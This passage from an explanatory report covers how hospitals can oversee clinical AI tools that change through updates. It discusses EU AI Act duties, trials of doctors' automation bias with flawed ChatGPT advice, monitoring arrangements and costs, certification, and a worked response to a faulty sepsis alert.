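Article 26 is stricter. It requires a hospital that uses a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", as Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) explain in *The EU AI Act*, a guide for healthcare facilities. They argue that hospitals should begin training now, and they cite a survey in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act. Their guide gives August 2026 as the deadline, but the Omnibus has since moved it to August 2028 for AI medical devices. The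 Commission's new power to limit requirements for such devices covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, but not Article 26, so hospitals should not expect the Commission to use this power to relax the oversight duty.

### What the trials of trained doctors measured

*A Competency Framework for Medical AI Education* (2026) notes that there is still little evidence on training programmes based on such frameworks. Studies of these programmes also need to test whether doctors accept fewer wrong answers from AI after a course, because doctors may gain knowledge and confidence without improving in this respect.

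Even a rise in the share of errors that clinicians catch can be misleading. In an invented example, nurses accept 90% of a tool's right outputs and reject 50% of its wrong ones before a course. Afterwards, they accept 70% of the right outputs and reject 70% of the wrong ones. If 950 of every 1,000 outputs are right, the nurses now catch ten more errors but wrongly reject 190 more right outputs. The course has made them more suspicious but no better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. A useful test therefore has to include both right and wrong outputs.

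Three randomised trials have tested doctors who had already taken a course on AI:

| Doctors | What differed between the groups | Difference in diagnostic score |
|---|---|---|
| 60 in Pakistan, with at least 10 hours of training | Whether they could use ChatGPT-4o | 27.5 points higher with access |
| 44 in Pakistan, with 20 hours of training | Whether ChatGPT-4o's advice contained planted errors | 14.0 points lower with errors |
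| 72 with AI training | Whether warning cues accompanied advice from ChatGPT-5.1 | 7.6 points higher with cues |

None of them compared trained doctors with untrained ones, so none measured what the training achieved.

The trial of 60 doctors tested whether access to ChatGPT-4o helps doctors who have been trained to use it, according to its registry entry, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025). *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports that the researchers trained everyone before they formed the groups, so the trial cannot show whether the training helped. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), the announcement of a talk, attributes the gain of 27.5 points to "a structured AI literacy intervention", but the figure seems to come from this trial. The gain is evidence that the tool helped,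 and it might have been just as large without the course.

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for the trial with planted errors that Sánchez's review mentioned, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gives the results. The 20-hour course had covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The doctors then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could choose to consult ChatGPT's advice. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the advice for three cases.

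Three other doctors marked the answers without knowing which group each came from. The average score was 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages cover all six cases, but everyone received sound advice in three of them. If the whole loss came from the other three, it was about 28 points in those cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the errors affected only those who did, their loss in the same three cases was roughly 40 points. These rough estimates suggest that a doctor who read a wrong answer was quite likely to be misled by it.

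So 20 hours of training did not make these doctors safe from bad advice. Untrained doctors might or might not have done worse. The cases were written, with no patient to examine and no colleague to ask. Half of the advice in the affected group was wrong, which would be a very high error rate for a product in use.

Practice on known failures seems a more promising way to teach than lectures, but there is very little evidence on it. The pilot in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) tested something fairly close. Second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then worked through cases in a web application with a built-in chatbot. They did not reliably recognise when the AI had helped or misled them. Because this was a pilot with students at the start of their training, it provides little evidence about experienced nurses. But it suggests that encountering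 errors is not enough if nobody points them out afterwards.

Clinical knowledge may protect people better than knowledge about AI. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation with 20 junior and senior radiology residents. The seniors had much lower odds of automation bias than the juniors (odds ratio 0.09). If juniors followed a wrong estimate half of the time, for example, seniors would do so about 8% of the time. The researchers want this confirmed in larger groups, and their cases consisted of text without real images. In the mammography experiment described earlier, experience gave much less protection.

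### Does training shift a design problem onto staff?

The trial with planted errors cannot show that education is useless, because everyone in it had the same course. Some people nevertheless conclude that hospitals should stop relying on education. Patel, in the newsletter *AI-Rx*, argues from the trial that automation bias has deeper causes than a lack of knowledge and "isn't an education problem". Both groups in the trial could use ChatGPT and differed in the planted errors, but the newsletter presents the 14-point loss as the effect of exposure to AI, and KAUST's announcement describes it as a comparison with unassisted doctors.

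The surgical wards' response to version 2 provides a better argument for the objection. Suppose 2,000 patients a year have an operation and stay for four days afterwards, and nurses screen each patient once in each of the two daily shifts. That makes 16,000 checks a year. At three minutes each, nurses would spend 800 hours a year making up for a weakness in the software. If the vendor kept version 1 running on those wards, the software would flag 22 more septic patients there each year than it does with version 2. Teaching nurses to work around the fault also makes it easier for the vendor not to fix it.

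Changing how the advice is presented can help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial of 72 doctors, again used six cases with errors in three. One group saw only ChatGPT's advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families. The second group scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

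A hospital could give staff a similar cue by running version 1 in the background and marking patients when the two versions disagree about them. In the invented example, this would mark all 40 septic patients that version 1 caught and version 2 misses. It would also mark some patients without sepsis, perhaps so many that nurses would start to ignore the marks.

However, such designs still need people who understand them. Every doctor in the traffic-light trial had AI training, so the trial does not show that cues can replace that training. The models behind the traffic light can also change without notice, and no design helps once the tool is off. In a pilot survey about ethical guidance, *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, some respondents wanted clinicians to keep the skills to practise without AI in case it fails.

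Training can also help to get design flaws fixed. In 2024 SIIM, a society for imaging informatics, reported on how the neuroradiologist Walter Wiggins and his colleagues collect feedback on their AI tools. Radiologists can comment on a result in a small on-screen panel, and the comments can inform both the teaching materials and improvements to the algorithm. The team also asks about correct findings, especially ones that the radiologist might have missed without AI. The panel makes reporting quick, but radiologists need to know what is worth reporting.

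It therefore seems reasonable to ask the vendor to remove faults first, and to train staff for those that remain or are still undiscovered. Training should not be a reason for a hospital to accept a poor update. The review of AI in gynaecology and obstetrics similarly holds institutions responsible for training and technical support, so that individual clinicians do not carry the whole burden.

### A one-hour exercise with a faulty update

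The exercise below is a proposal, and its figures are invented. Groups of six nurses and doctors use a training copy of the patient record that contains a faulty update of the sepsis alert. They first work alone, so that nobody can follow the most senior person in the room.

| Minutes | What staff do | What the organiser watches for |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Read a notice announcing "a minor improvement" | Whether anyone asks which patients it affects |
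| 5–25 | Assess 12 patients and mark each output of the alert as believable or doubtful | Missed faults, and doubts about correct outputs |
| 25–35 | Report any fault by the usual route, marked as a test | Whether the report gives the patient, the time, the version and what should have happened |
| 35–50 | Learn that the alert is off, and assess four new patients with the ward's checklist | Whether they find the two who have sepsis |
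| 50–60 | Hear which outputs were wrong, and discuss what they overlooked | Which signs of failure the next notice should explain |

The alert is wrong about four of the 12 patients. Three have sepsis after an operation but set off no alert. The fourth sets off a false alert while eating lunch, because the change of laboratory units described earlier makes a normal lactate of 1.5 millimoles per litre appear on the screen as 13.5. The other eight patients are classified correctly, two with an alert and six without.

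To pass, a participant has to doubt at least three of the four wrong outputs and at most two of the eight right ones. Someone who doubts every output fails, and someone who tosses a coin for each patient has less than a 5% chance of passing.

Simulation studies offer better evidence that the format is practical than that it works. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, researchers at Imperial College London put 38 intensive-care physicians, half junior and half senior, through a physical simulation that took about an hour each. An hour is therefore long enough to study working doctors in a realistic setting, although these doctors had volunteered and were paid. The study of radiology residents presents simulation as a safe way to see how clinicians and AI interact before real patients are involved. In both studies, the researchers observed how doctors made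 decisions but did not test whether the session made them better at catching errors later. The proposed exercise ends with a discussion because the medical students practised with a chatbot and still could not reliably tell when it had misled them.

Staff who know they are in an exercise will look for faults, and four wrong outputs in 12 is a far higher rate than they would see on a ward. The organiser can reduce this problem by giving some groups an update with no faults. Even then, more of the staff will pass the exercise than would notice a fault on a busy night.

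A hospital could find out whether the exercise works with little extra work, because it cannot release everyone from the wards in the same week anyway. It could randomly choose who goes first, then test both groups before the second group does the exercise. If the exercise raised the share of staff who notice a particular fault from 50% to 70%, the hospital would need about 93 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The test should come a few weeks after the first group's exercise and use a new fault, such as an alert that no longer fires for patients on dialysis. Staff tested on the original fault might pass just because they remember not to trust the alert after an operation.

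## How can a hospital organise the oversight?

A nurse who has learned to recognise a missing alert needs someone to report it to. That person has to find out whether the tool has changed, and someone must be able to switch the tool off. Hospitals can easily leave these jobs unassigned because the wards, the IT department and the vendor are all involved, and each may assume that another is watching the algorithm.

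### Who does what

A working arrangement needs at least six parts. The details for the sepsis alert are invented.

| Part | For the sepsis alert | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of tools and versions | An entry with the version, threshold, wards, inputs and fallback | The laboratory changes a code without knowing that the alert uses it |
| Clinical owner | A consultant in acute medicine, with a deputy | Nobody can judge whether a complaint matters for patients |
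| Technical monitor | A data analyst who checks the control chart every Monday | Missed cases add up and nobody counts them |
| Committee | Meets monthly to accept or refuse updates and retire tools | Each department takes whatever the vendor sends |
| Reporting route for staff | One telephone extension and a button in the patient record | Five doctors tell five different people about one odd case each |
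| Authority to switch off | The duty manager, at any hour | A fault found on Friday night lasts until Monday |

The other parts of the oversight depend on the inventory. It should list each tool's inputs, so that a laboratory planning to change how it reports lactate can look up every program that uses lactate. It must also include AI features added to software the hospital already owns, which nobody may have thought of as new tools.

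An inventory soon goes out of date unless someone has to review it. *Giving Your Electronic Health Record a Checkup After COVID-19* (2021) describes how NYU Langone Health in New York handled this for its decision-support tools in general, not just AI. The hospital system used to review its alerts as needed and keep its inventory in a spreadsheet. It then moved the inventory to a platform that can message each alert's owner a link. The owner checks how often the alert fires and records the review, and a committee can see which owners have done so.

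NYU Langone began by reviewing alerts that fire often and that staff often override. This is a good way to find nuisance alerts, but it would miss a sepsis alert that has lost sensitivity, because such an alert fires less often than before. A hospital therefore also needs to review tools whose alerts have become less frequent.

The clinical owner should use the tool but have no stake in its success. Brady and colleagues warn that conflicts of interest can arise when radiologists work with companies that market AI. A doctor who helped build a tool, or persuaded the hospital to buy it, may also be slow to conclude that it has failed.

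The committee's workload needs a limit. In the hypothetical hospital with 40 tools and 160 updates a year, the committee would have to consider about 13 updates at each monthly meeting, which would take more than three hours at 15 minutes each. Instead, the tools' owners could handle updates that need only a log entry, and the committee could discuss those that change what clinicians do or make a tool worse for some patients. If one update in ten is of this kind, the committee would have one or two to discuss at each meeting.

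Switching a tool off should be easier than switching it back on. An unnecessary 12-hour pause of the sepsis alert would mean missing about half a correct alert on average (400 a year divided by 730 half-days), so it is acceptable for the duty manager to be wrong now and then. Restarting the alert too early could expose patients to the same fault for weeks, so that decision should wait for a test. Other tools may need a different rule. If a hospital relies on a program to put urgent scans at the top of the list, pausing it could delay treatment.

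The duty manager also needs a reliable way to switch the program off. If the program runs on the vendor's servers, the hospital's IT staff must be able to block its output, and they should test this before they need it.

### A quality-improvement unit for AI

Hospitals already have quality-improvement programmes, which use standard methods to make care more consistent and improve its results. Feng, Phillips and colleagues propose a similar unit for clinical algorithms, called *AI-QI*. It would monitor the algorithms, tell users how well each one is performing, and revise or suspend any that have become much worse.

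A single department usually leads a quality-improvement project, but Feng, Phillips and colleagues think AI needs an oversight unit that serves the whole hospital, because no clinical department has all the necessary skills. The unit has to obtain and manage data, understand statistics and machine learning, and fit AI tools into clinical work. An existing department of biostatistics or epidemiology could host it, or the hospital could set up a department of clinical AI that also develops and deploys models.

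Placing the oversight unit in a department that develops models would be convenient, since the staff would know the models well. But the department would then be checking its own work, which is the usual objection to monitoring by a vendor. A hospital that chooses this option could have the unit measure performance and let a committee with members from outside the department decide how to respond.

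The proposal depends on the hospital already handling its data well. The IT department has to build the data feeds and display the results where clinicians will see them. Feng, Phillips and colleagues acknowledge that very few studies have evaluated continuous monitoring and maintenance on medical data, and that most of those used simulations or a single private dataset. The case for an AI-QI unit is therefore reasonable, but there is little evidence yet on how much it would improve care.

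### Dividing the work with the vendor

A hospital has to agree with the vendor on who will monitor and update a tool before adopting it. Feng, Phillips and colleagues compare three arrangements.

| | Vendor does the work | Hospital does the work | They share it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict of interest | The vendor judges its own product | The vendor has no part in the judgement | Smaller, if the hospital judges performance |
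| Data | From many hospitals | From one hospital | Both |
| Choice of measures | Mostly the vendor's | Entirely the hospital's | By agreement |
| Work for the hospital | Least | Most | In between |

They expect most hospitals to share the work with the vendor. The hospital would adjust the algorithm for its own patients, and the vendor would make larger updates that require data from many sites. They also argue that the vendor should help design the monitoring but someone independent should carry it out.

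Another reason to share the work is that hospitals and vendors can detect different faults. Suppose the sepsis alert runs in 50 similar hospitals, which together treat 25,000 septic patients a year. If a new laboratory code lowers sensitivity from 80% to 66% in one hospital, sensitivity across all 50 falls only to 79.7%. The vendor would miss the problem unless it plotted each hospital separately, but the affected hospital's own chart would probably show it within two months.

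If a new version lowers sensitivity by two percentage points everywhere, each hospital would miss about 110 septic patients a year instead of 100, a difference that could easily be chance. In three months, however, the vendor would count about 1,375 missed patients across all the hospitals when it expected 1,250. An excess that large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times.

The vendor can pool results across hospitals only if they send it their final diagnoses and it is willing to analyse them. A vendor that finds a small loss of sensitivity after an update has a commercial reason to report a different measure instead. The contract could therefore require the vendor to give every customer the same pooled results, and to warn them all within a day or two when one hospital finds a fault.

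Cost is harder to compare. Feng, Phillips and colleagues say only that the hospital's burden is smallest when the vendor does the work. The vendor will presumably include that work in its price, so a hospital should ask for a separate quotation for it before deciding that this arrangement is cheaper.

### Checkpoints at Duke and Stanford

Duke Health's programme, ABCDS Oversight, takes each clinical algorithm through four phases with checkpoints, according to *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*. The team tests the model on past records in the model development phase and runs it on new patients in the silent evaluation phase. Reviewers therefore assess the same tool several times, and it can fail a later checkpoint after passing an earlier one.

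Afdideh and colleagues describe Duke's approach as committee decisions and periodic human review, and contrast it with AEGIS, the automated system they propose. AEGIS compares each new version of an algorithm with a floor for safe performance and a fixed reference. It rejects a version that falls below the floor and sends one that falls below only the reference to clinicians for review. With a hypothetical floor of 75% and a reference of 80%, AEGIS would approve a sepsis alert with a sensitivity of 82%, refer one with 78% to clinicians and reject one with 70%.

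In a test by Afdideh and colleagues on a sepsis model, AEGIS produced all four of its possible decisions: approval, conditional approval, clinical review and rejection. One version received conditional approval because the data had drifted between sites, and the next went to clinical review because its performance had fallen below the reference.

They have an interest in showing that their system does more than Duke's. Still, fixed limits could save a committee a lot of time by settling the obvious cases, though not that of version 2 of the sepsis alert, which is better overall but worse for patients who have had operations.

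Stanford's assessment is called FURM, for "fair, useful, and reliable AI models". *An Acceptance Criteria Framework for Determining the Implementation Fit*, which deals with language models in public health, describes FURM's three stages. Reviewers consider what a tool is for and why it is needed, then how it will fit into the work, and finally what effect it is likely to have. The paper calls the resulting decision well informed but criticises FURM for having no specific performance test that a tool must pass.

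That matters for updates as well as for new tools. If the reviewers never wrote down how good the first version had to be, nobody can say whether the fifth is still good enough. But the paper proposes its own acceptance test, so it naturally emphasises this gap. FURM also covers whether the hospital needs the tool at all, which a performance test would leave out.

### The Joint Commission's guidance and the first certificate

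Most US hospitals have accreditation from the Joint Commission, an independent non-profit organisation, and the federal government relies on this accreditation when it admits hospitals to Medicare. The Joint Commission's guidance on AI is therefore influential even when it is voluntary. On 17 September 2025 the Joint Commission published guidance with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a membership body of health systems, companies and patient groups. CHAI (2025) announced this guidance as the first instalment of their joint work.

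Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* has seven elements: governance, patient privacy, data security, quality monitoring, reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and training. Several of its recommendations concern tools that change:

- A named person with technical expertise should lead the use of AI across the organisation.
- The hospital should settle who monitors a tool when it negotiates the contract.
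- Tools that inform clinical decisions need more frequent checks than tools that help with administration.
- The vendor and the hospital's monitors should have a clear channel for news of updates, since an update may call for an unplanned check.
- Staff should treat a major loss of performance after an update as a patient safety event if it contributes to harm or a near miss.

The governance group does not have to be a new team, and the hospital's board should hear regularly how the tools are performing. This is sensible advice, but the guidance gives no review intervals, does not call for a clinical owner for each tool, and does not mention who may switch a tool off at night.

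CHAI (2026) followed in May with eight playbooks on subjects such as policy, resources and managing outside suppliers. More than 100 healthcare organisations contributed. CHAI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026), a set of slides for small providers in New York, summarises the playbooks as practical first steps. Some of these steps were missing from the earlier guidance, such as listing the tools in use, defining "escalation and override paths", and deciding in advance when to decommission a tool. The slides also recommend reviewing each vendor yearly. If a tool were updated four times a year, three updates would go unreviewed unless the hospital also checked each one as it arrived.

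On 1 June 2026 Joint Commission (2026) launched a voluntary certification for hospitals and health systems, including those it does not accredit. The certification assesses how an organisation governs and monitors AI, not individual products. A certified hospital could therefore still have a poor sepsis alert, though it should be more likely to notice the problem.

Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a network of 18 hospitals in New Jersey, announced in July that it was the first to earn the certificate. The process took three weeks, according to TechTarget's *Inside Hackensack Meridian's first-in-nation Joint Commission AI certification*. The Joint Commission chose which staff to interview and picked tools to examine from an inventory. It also wanted to see how the network scored the risk of each tool. Applicants with several hospitals must have one body that manages AI for all of them, much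 as Feng, Phillips and colleagues suggest for a single hospital.

Joel Klein, the network's chief digital officer, suggests scoring clinicians' unease about a tool as zero for no concerns, two for moderate concerns and three for serious ones, then adding up the scores. A hospital that copies this should also look at the separate scores, because a tool with one serious concern would total three, while a tool with two moderate concerns would total four and appear riskier.

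An outside firm seems to have done much of the work. Biz New Orleans' *BENZAIT Powers Nation’s 1st Healthcare AI Certification* reports that BENZAIT, a company with 14 employees, helps a health system assess risks, manage vendors and track its tools. The article does not name the client, but it must be Hackensack Meridian, because the article describes it as the first system to earn the certificate. The client had for years assessed tools before buying them. To prepare for certification, it added specific procedures for monitoring tools in use and reporting safety problems.

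This suggests that the certification improved the part of the programme that matters most when tools change. However, the account is not independent evidence, because it comes from a company that sells such help and plans to launch governance software. Neither Hackensack Meridian Health nor TechTarget reports how many tools the network has changed or withdrawn, which would better show whether the monitoring leads to action.

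### How many hospitals monitor their tools

*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a systematic review, reports that 58.1% of US hospitals in a national sample monitored their tools after implementation in 2024. Most of those hospitals lacked continuous drift detection. The review also reports that 47.4% of hospitals did not evaluate accuracy after deployment, but it wrongly calls this a majority, so its summary of the survey should be read with some caution.

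The word "monitored" could also mean anything from a yearly look at the number of alerts to a weekly chart of missed cases. Robert Califf, then FDA commissioner, was much more pessimistic than the hospitals in the survey. He said he did not believe any US health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use, according to Scientific American's *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run*. He and the hospitals probably had different standards in mind.

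A national average is likely to hide a gap between large and small hospitals. According to CHAI, community health centres have little IT and data infrastructure, overstretched compliance staff, high turnover and weak bargaining power with vendors. Small hospitals presumably share many of these problems, and each would make monitoring harder.

### What the monitoring costs

Scientific American reports that an audit of two models at Stanford for fairness and reliability took 115 hours of work, spread over eight to ten months. One person could do that work in about three weeks, so the rest of the time may have gone on waiting for data or for people to be available. An audit that takes most of a year does not protect against a sudden fault, so a hospital also needs frequent, simple checks.

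Those take much less time. The Mayo Clinic's twice-weekly checks of its palliative care model take 9 to 17 hours a year if nothing is wrong, not counting the six months the team spent building its website.

These figures allow a rough estimate for the hospital with 40 tools. If every tool needed a yearly audit like Stanford's and two checks a week, the work would take about 3,000 hours a year, or nearly two full-time posts. The hospital could instead sort its tools by risk:

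| | 10 tools close to clinical decisions | 30 other tools |
|---|---|---|
| Audits (58 hours each) | Every year: 580 hours | Every three years: 580 hours |
| Routine checks (10 minutes each) | Twice a week: 170 hours | Once a month: 60 hours |

The total is about 1,400 hours a year, a little less than one full-time post. At an assumed $100 an hour, including overheads, that costs $140,000, or $14 per admission. The estimate leaves out software, the time of clinical owners and the investigation of alarms, so the real cost would be higher.

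When a hospital sorts its programs by risk, it should rate the risk of a missing output separately from the risk of a wrong one. CHAI's slides include a tool that rates risk on points such as how close the program is to the patient and whether an expert reviews its output before anyone acts. The sepsis alert would score well on expert review, because a nurse always sees the patient before treatment starts. But nobody reviews the alerts that fail to appear, and those are the dangerous errors.

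The benefit is even harder to quantify, but one case from the University of Pennsylvania gives some idea of it. Its health system uses an algorithm to prompt oncologists to talk to patients about their end-of-life wishes. A routine check found that the algorithm had become seven percentage points worse at predicting who would die during the pandemic. Ravi Parikh, who led the study, told KFF Health News, which wrote the Scientific American article, that the algorithm had failed hundreds of times to prompt this conversation. Some of those patients may have had chemotherapy they did not need. Nobody can say how long the problem would have lasted without the check.

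### Options for a small hospital

The cost of monitoring depends more on the number of tools than on the number of patients. A hospital with 2,000 admissions a year and the same 40 tools would pay $70 per admission instead of $14. It would also learn less from the monitoring. If it had 100 septic patients a year, a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70% would mean ten more missed cases a year, or less than one a month.

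The simplest response is to have fewer tools. If a hospital cannot say who would notice if a tool failed, it has a good reason not to buy that tool.

Several small hospitals could also share a monitoring service, an option CHAI's slides recommend exploring. If five hospitals with 2,000 admissions each used the same tools and the same definition of sepsis, one analyst could serve all of them, and the cost per admission would fall towards $14. Together they would have as many septic patients as the larger hospital. The analyst would still need a separate chart for each hospital to detect a fault in one hospital's data feed.

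Hospitals may hesitate to send patient data to a shared service. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* tested an alternative for radiology tools at two UK National Health Service sites. The data stay at each site, and a central team sees only how the AI is behaving. The platform tracks the images going in, the AI's results, and how often radiologists agree with them. It worked technically, but only in a simulated clinical environment.

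The researchers use agreement between radiologists and the AI only to prompt a closer look, because a change in it can have more than one cause. If agreement rises, the AI may have improved, or the radiologists may have stopped checking its output.

A small hospital could also pay a firm such as BENZAIT to do the monitoring, or let the vendor do it and check the vendor's results once a year against a sample of patients' charts. Either way, the hospital still needs its own clinical owner for each tool, a fallback that its nurses know, and someone on site who can switch the tool off. One doctor might be the clinical owner of five tools. Joint Commission and CHAI suggest using existing quality and safety teams for this kind of work.

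The Joint Commission's leaders say their certification is meant to suit small rural clinics as well as major health systems (Olsen, 2026, *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?*). The first certificate went to a network of 18 hospitals that had help from an outside firm, so the claim about small clinics still needs testing.

### One alarm, from Monday to Friday

The control chart described earlier gave an alarm in week 10, after the sepsis alert had missed 20 of about 58 septic patients in six weeks. About 12 misses would have been normal. The hospital might respond as follows. The events and time limits are illustrative, and a hospital would have to set its own limits.

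| Step | Who is responsible | Time limit | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the alarm | Technical monitor | 1 hour | She recounts the missed cases on Monday at 09:00 and calls the clinical owner |
| Make quick checks | Technical monitor | 4 hours after the alarm | Version and threshold are unchanged, but lactate results are missing more often than usual |
| Decide whether to pause | Clinical owner, or duty manager out of hours | 30 minutes | The owner pauses the alert at 13:30 |
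| Start the fallback | Nurse in charge of each ward | 1 hour | Nurses begin to screen every inpatient with the ward's checklist |
| Find and repair the cause | Technical monitor, with the laboratory and the vendor | 3 working days | On Wednesday she links a new laboratory code to the old input |
| Test the repair | Statistician in the central team | 1 working day | On Thursday he runs the alert on the stored records |
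| Return, restrict or retire the tool | Clinical owner and committee chair | 1 working day | The alert returns on Friday at 10:00 |
| Review the event | Committee | Next monthly meeting | The laboratory agrees to consult the inventory before it changes a code |

The quick checks come before the pause because the alarm may be false. A chart like this one gives a false alarm about every 47 weeks. If all 40 tools had such a chart and the hospital paused a tool at every alarm, it would have about 44 needless pauses a year, and staff would soon stop taking them seriously. But if someone reports a fault that is clearly endangering a patient, the duty manager should pause the tool at once.

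On Monday afternoon the owner knows that something is wrong with the lactate results, but not which patients it affects. She cannot tell nurses whom to watch, so the safeguard has to cover everyone. She then has to decide whether the alert should stay on while nurses screen. These are the invented results for every 100 septic patients:

| What the hospital does | Septic patients found |
|---|---|
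| Leaves the alert on and tells nobody | 77 |
| Pauses the alert and screens everyone | 85 |
| Leaves the alert on, and nurses screen as carefully as without it | 95 |
| Leaves the alert on, and nurses screen much less carefully because they trust it | 82 |

Leaving the alert on gives the best result, but only if nurses do not let it influence their screening. The last row shows the result if they find a little over half as many of the missed patients as they would without the alert. That is roughly what happened with unmarked cancers in the experiment with ten breast-screening readers. The owner knows her wards and thinks busy nurses would skip the checklist if the alert were running, so she pauses the alert. Another owner could reasonably decide differently, which is why a clinician should make this decision.

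If patients stay for four days on average, the hospital has about 110 inpatients. Under the fallback, nurses screen each of them twice a day, at three minutes a time, which takes 11 hours of nursing time a day. The first round also checks for patients already on the wards whom the alert has missed.

On Tuesday, the technical monitor discovers that the emergency department has had a new blood analyser since week 5. The analyser sends lactate results under a code that the program does not recognise, so the program has treated them as missing and given the affected patients lower scores. The program keeps running in the background during the pause so the team can see whether lactate results arrive again after the repair.

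For Thursday's test, the statistician restores the missing results and reruns the alert on data from the same six weeks. It now flags 46 of the 58 septic patients (79%) instead of 38, and produces 112 false alerts, close to the usual 110 or so. A sensitivity based on 58 patients is imprecise, but the repaired alert flags eight patients it had missed without adding many false alerts, and a known cause explains both the fault and when it began.

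When the alert returns, the wards get a notice and stop the general screening. The technical monitor resets the chart to zero, because it would otherwise sound another alarm immediately. She also lowers its limit from 4 to 2 for the first eight weeks, so that the alarm sounds earlier if the fault comes back.

Some faults are harder to fix. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* lists the other options, depending on the risk: recalibrate the tool, retrain it, restrict its use or withdraw it. If nobody could link the new code, for example, the hospital might use the alert only for patients whose blood goes to the main laboratory.

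The committee should decide beforehand what would lead it to retire the alert. It might do so if a repair takes more than 30 days, if the same fault causes a second pause within six months, or if the alert turns out to make no difference. The four days without the alert would include only about five septic patients, too few to show whether it makes a difference.

Whatever happens to the alert, the clinical owner also has to trace the eight patients with sepsis who had no alert because of the new code. Their doctors can then find out whether treatment came too late.

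## Who is responsible for a harmful change, and where is it reported?

In the invented sepsis example, the alert missed eight patients because of the new laboratory code. Suppose one of them died. The emergency department installed the analyser, the laboratory let it use a new code, and the vendor's program treated the unknown code as a missing result without warning anyone. The hospital took six weeks to detect the fault, and the doctor on duty may have taken the lack of an alert as reassurance. Any of these parties might have prevented the death, so it is not obvious who should be held responsible.

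### Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides human oversight between the company that supplies a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it. Article 14 applies to the supplier, usually the device's manufacturer. It must design the system so that the people overseeing it can, as far as is appropriate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies and unexpected performance;
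- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- stop it safely.

For the sepsis alert, the last of these requires little more than a working off switch. The first is harder to provide because a nurse cannot detect a fall in sensitivity from her own patients. A manufacturer could probably do more to meet this requirement by giving the hospital every score and version number than by adding a panel to the nurse's screen.

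Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A nurse who recognises a fault but cannot get the alert paused lacks the necessary authority. Dennstädt and colleagues list the hospital's other duties, which include following the instructions for use, monitoring the system and keeping its logs. The hospital must also make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative, so it could be at least partly responsible for the missing lactate results.

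If the hospital has reason to think that the system endangers patients even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the vendor and the authorities without undue delay. It must report a serious incident to the vendor immediately. (The guide by Dennstädt and colleagues places serious-incident reporting in Article 72, but it is in Article 73.)

Hospitals must keep the logs for at least six months. A hospital that deleted them after six months would have data on only about 250 septic patients for comparing two versions of the alert. That is too few for the comparison in the section on training, which needed 630.

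Breaches of the high-risk rules can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides how far fines apply to public bodies, which would include many hospitals.

After the 2026 amendments, these duties start on 2 August 2028 for AI medical devices. They start on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists separately as high-risk, such as emergency patient triage. A system already on the market by the relevant date generally comes under the rules only once its design changes significantly, so an update could trigger the hospital's duties.

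The amendments may also create a mismatch between the two articles, because the European Commission's new power to limit requirements for medical devices covers Article 14 but not Article 26. If the Commission used this power, the hospital's duty to oversee a device would stay the same, but the manufacturer's duty to make that oversight possible would come from a different law.

### Physicians as the vendor's testers

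The Act does not specify how a hospital should oversee a program that changes. Raz and colleagues, who are studying hospitals that adopted clinical AI early, want this clarified. They also want the law to distinguish between hospitals and individual clinicians, since "deployer", the Act's word for the user of a system, can mean either. An employed doctor normally works under her hospital's authority, so the hospital is the deployer, but a doctor with her own practice may have to carry out all the deployer's duties herself.

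In the meantime, hospitals develop their own procedures. Raz and colleagues describe physicians who act as the AI's "QA testers", working out where a tool is good enough and where its factory settings produce too many alerts. Vendors appoint "champions" among the staff to help. Raz and colleagues call this approach "use first, trust later" and think someone should monitor it.

This arrangement can produce useful local knowledge, but it makes responsibility harder to trace. If a champion on one ward learns that the alert is unreliable after surgery and tells only her colleagues, neither the hospital nor the vendor has a record of the problem. Raz and colleagues also observe that clinicians may avoid some features that would create a record, such as a chat function for consulting one another. They do not report how many hospitals work this way.

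### Liability for an update that nobody noticed

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 26. The duties come from FDA rules, state negligence law and the hospital's contract with the vendor.

| | Main duty | What an injured patient might argue |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Test changes, stay within the FDA's authorisation and investigate complaints | The new version was defective, or the company did not warn of its weakness |
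| Hospital | Take reasonable care over its equipment and the training of its staff | It accepted the update untested, or did not pass on the warning |
| Clinician | Treat patients as a competent colleague would | She relied on the lack of an alert despite signs of sepsis |

No US court appears to have published a judgment on an injury caused by an unnoticed update to a clinical algorithm. Predictions about such a case therefore rest on older decisions about devices and software.

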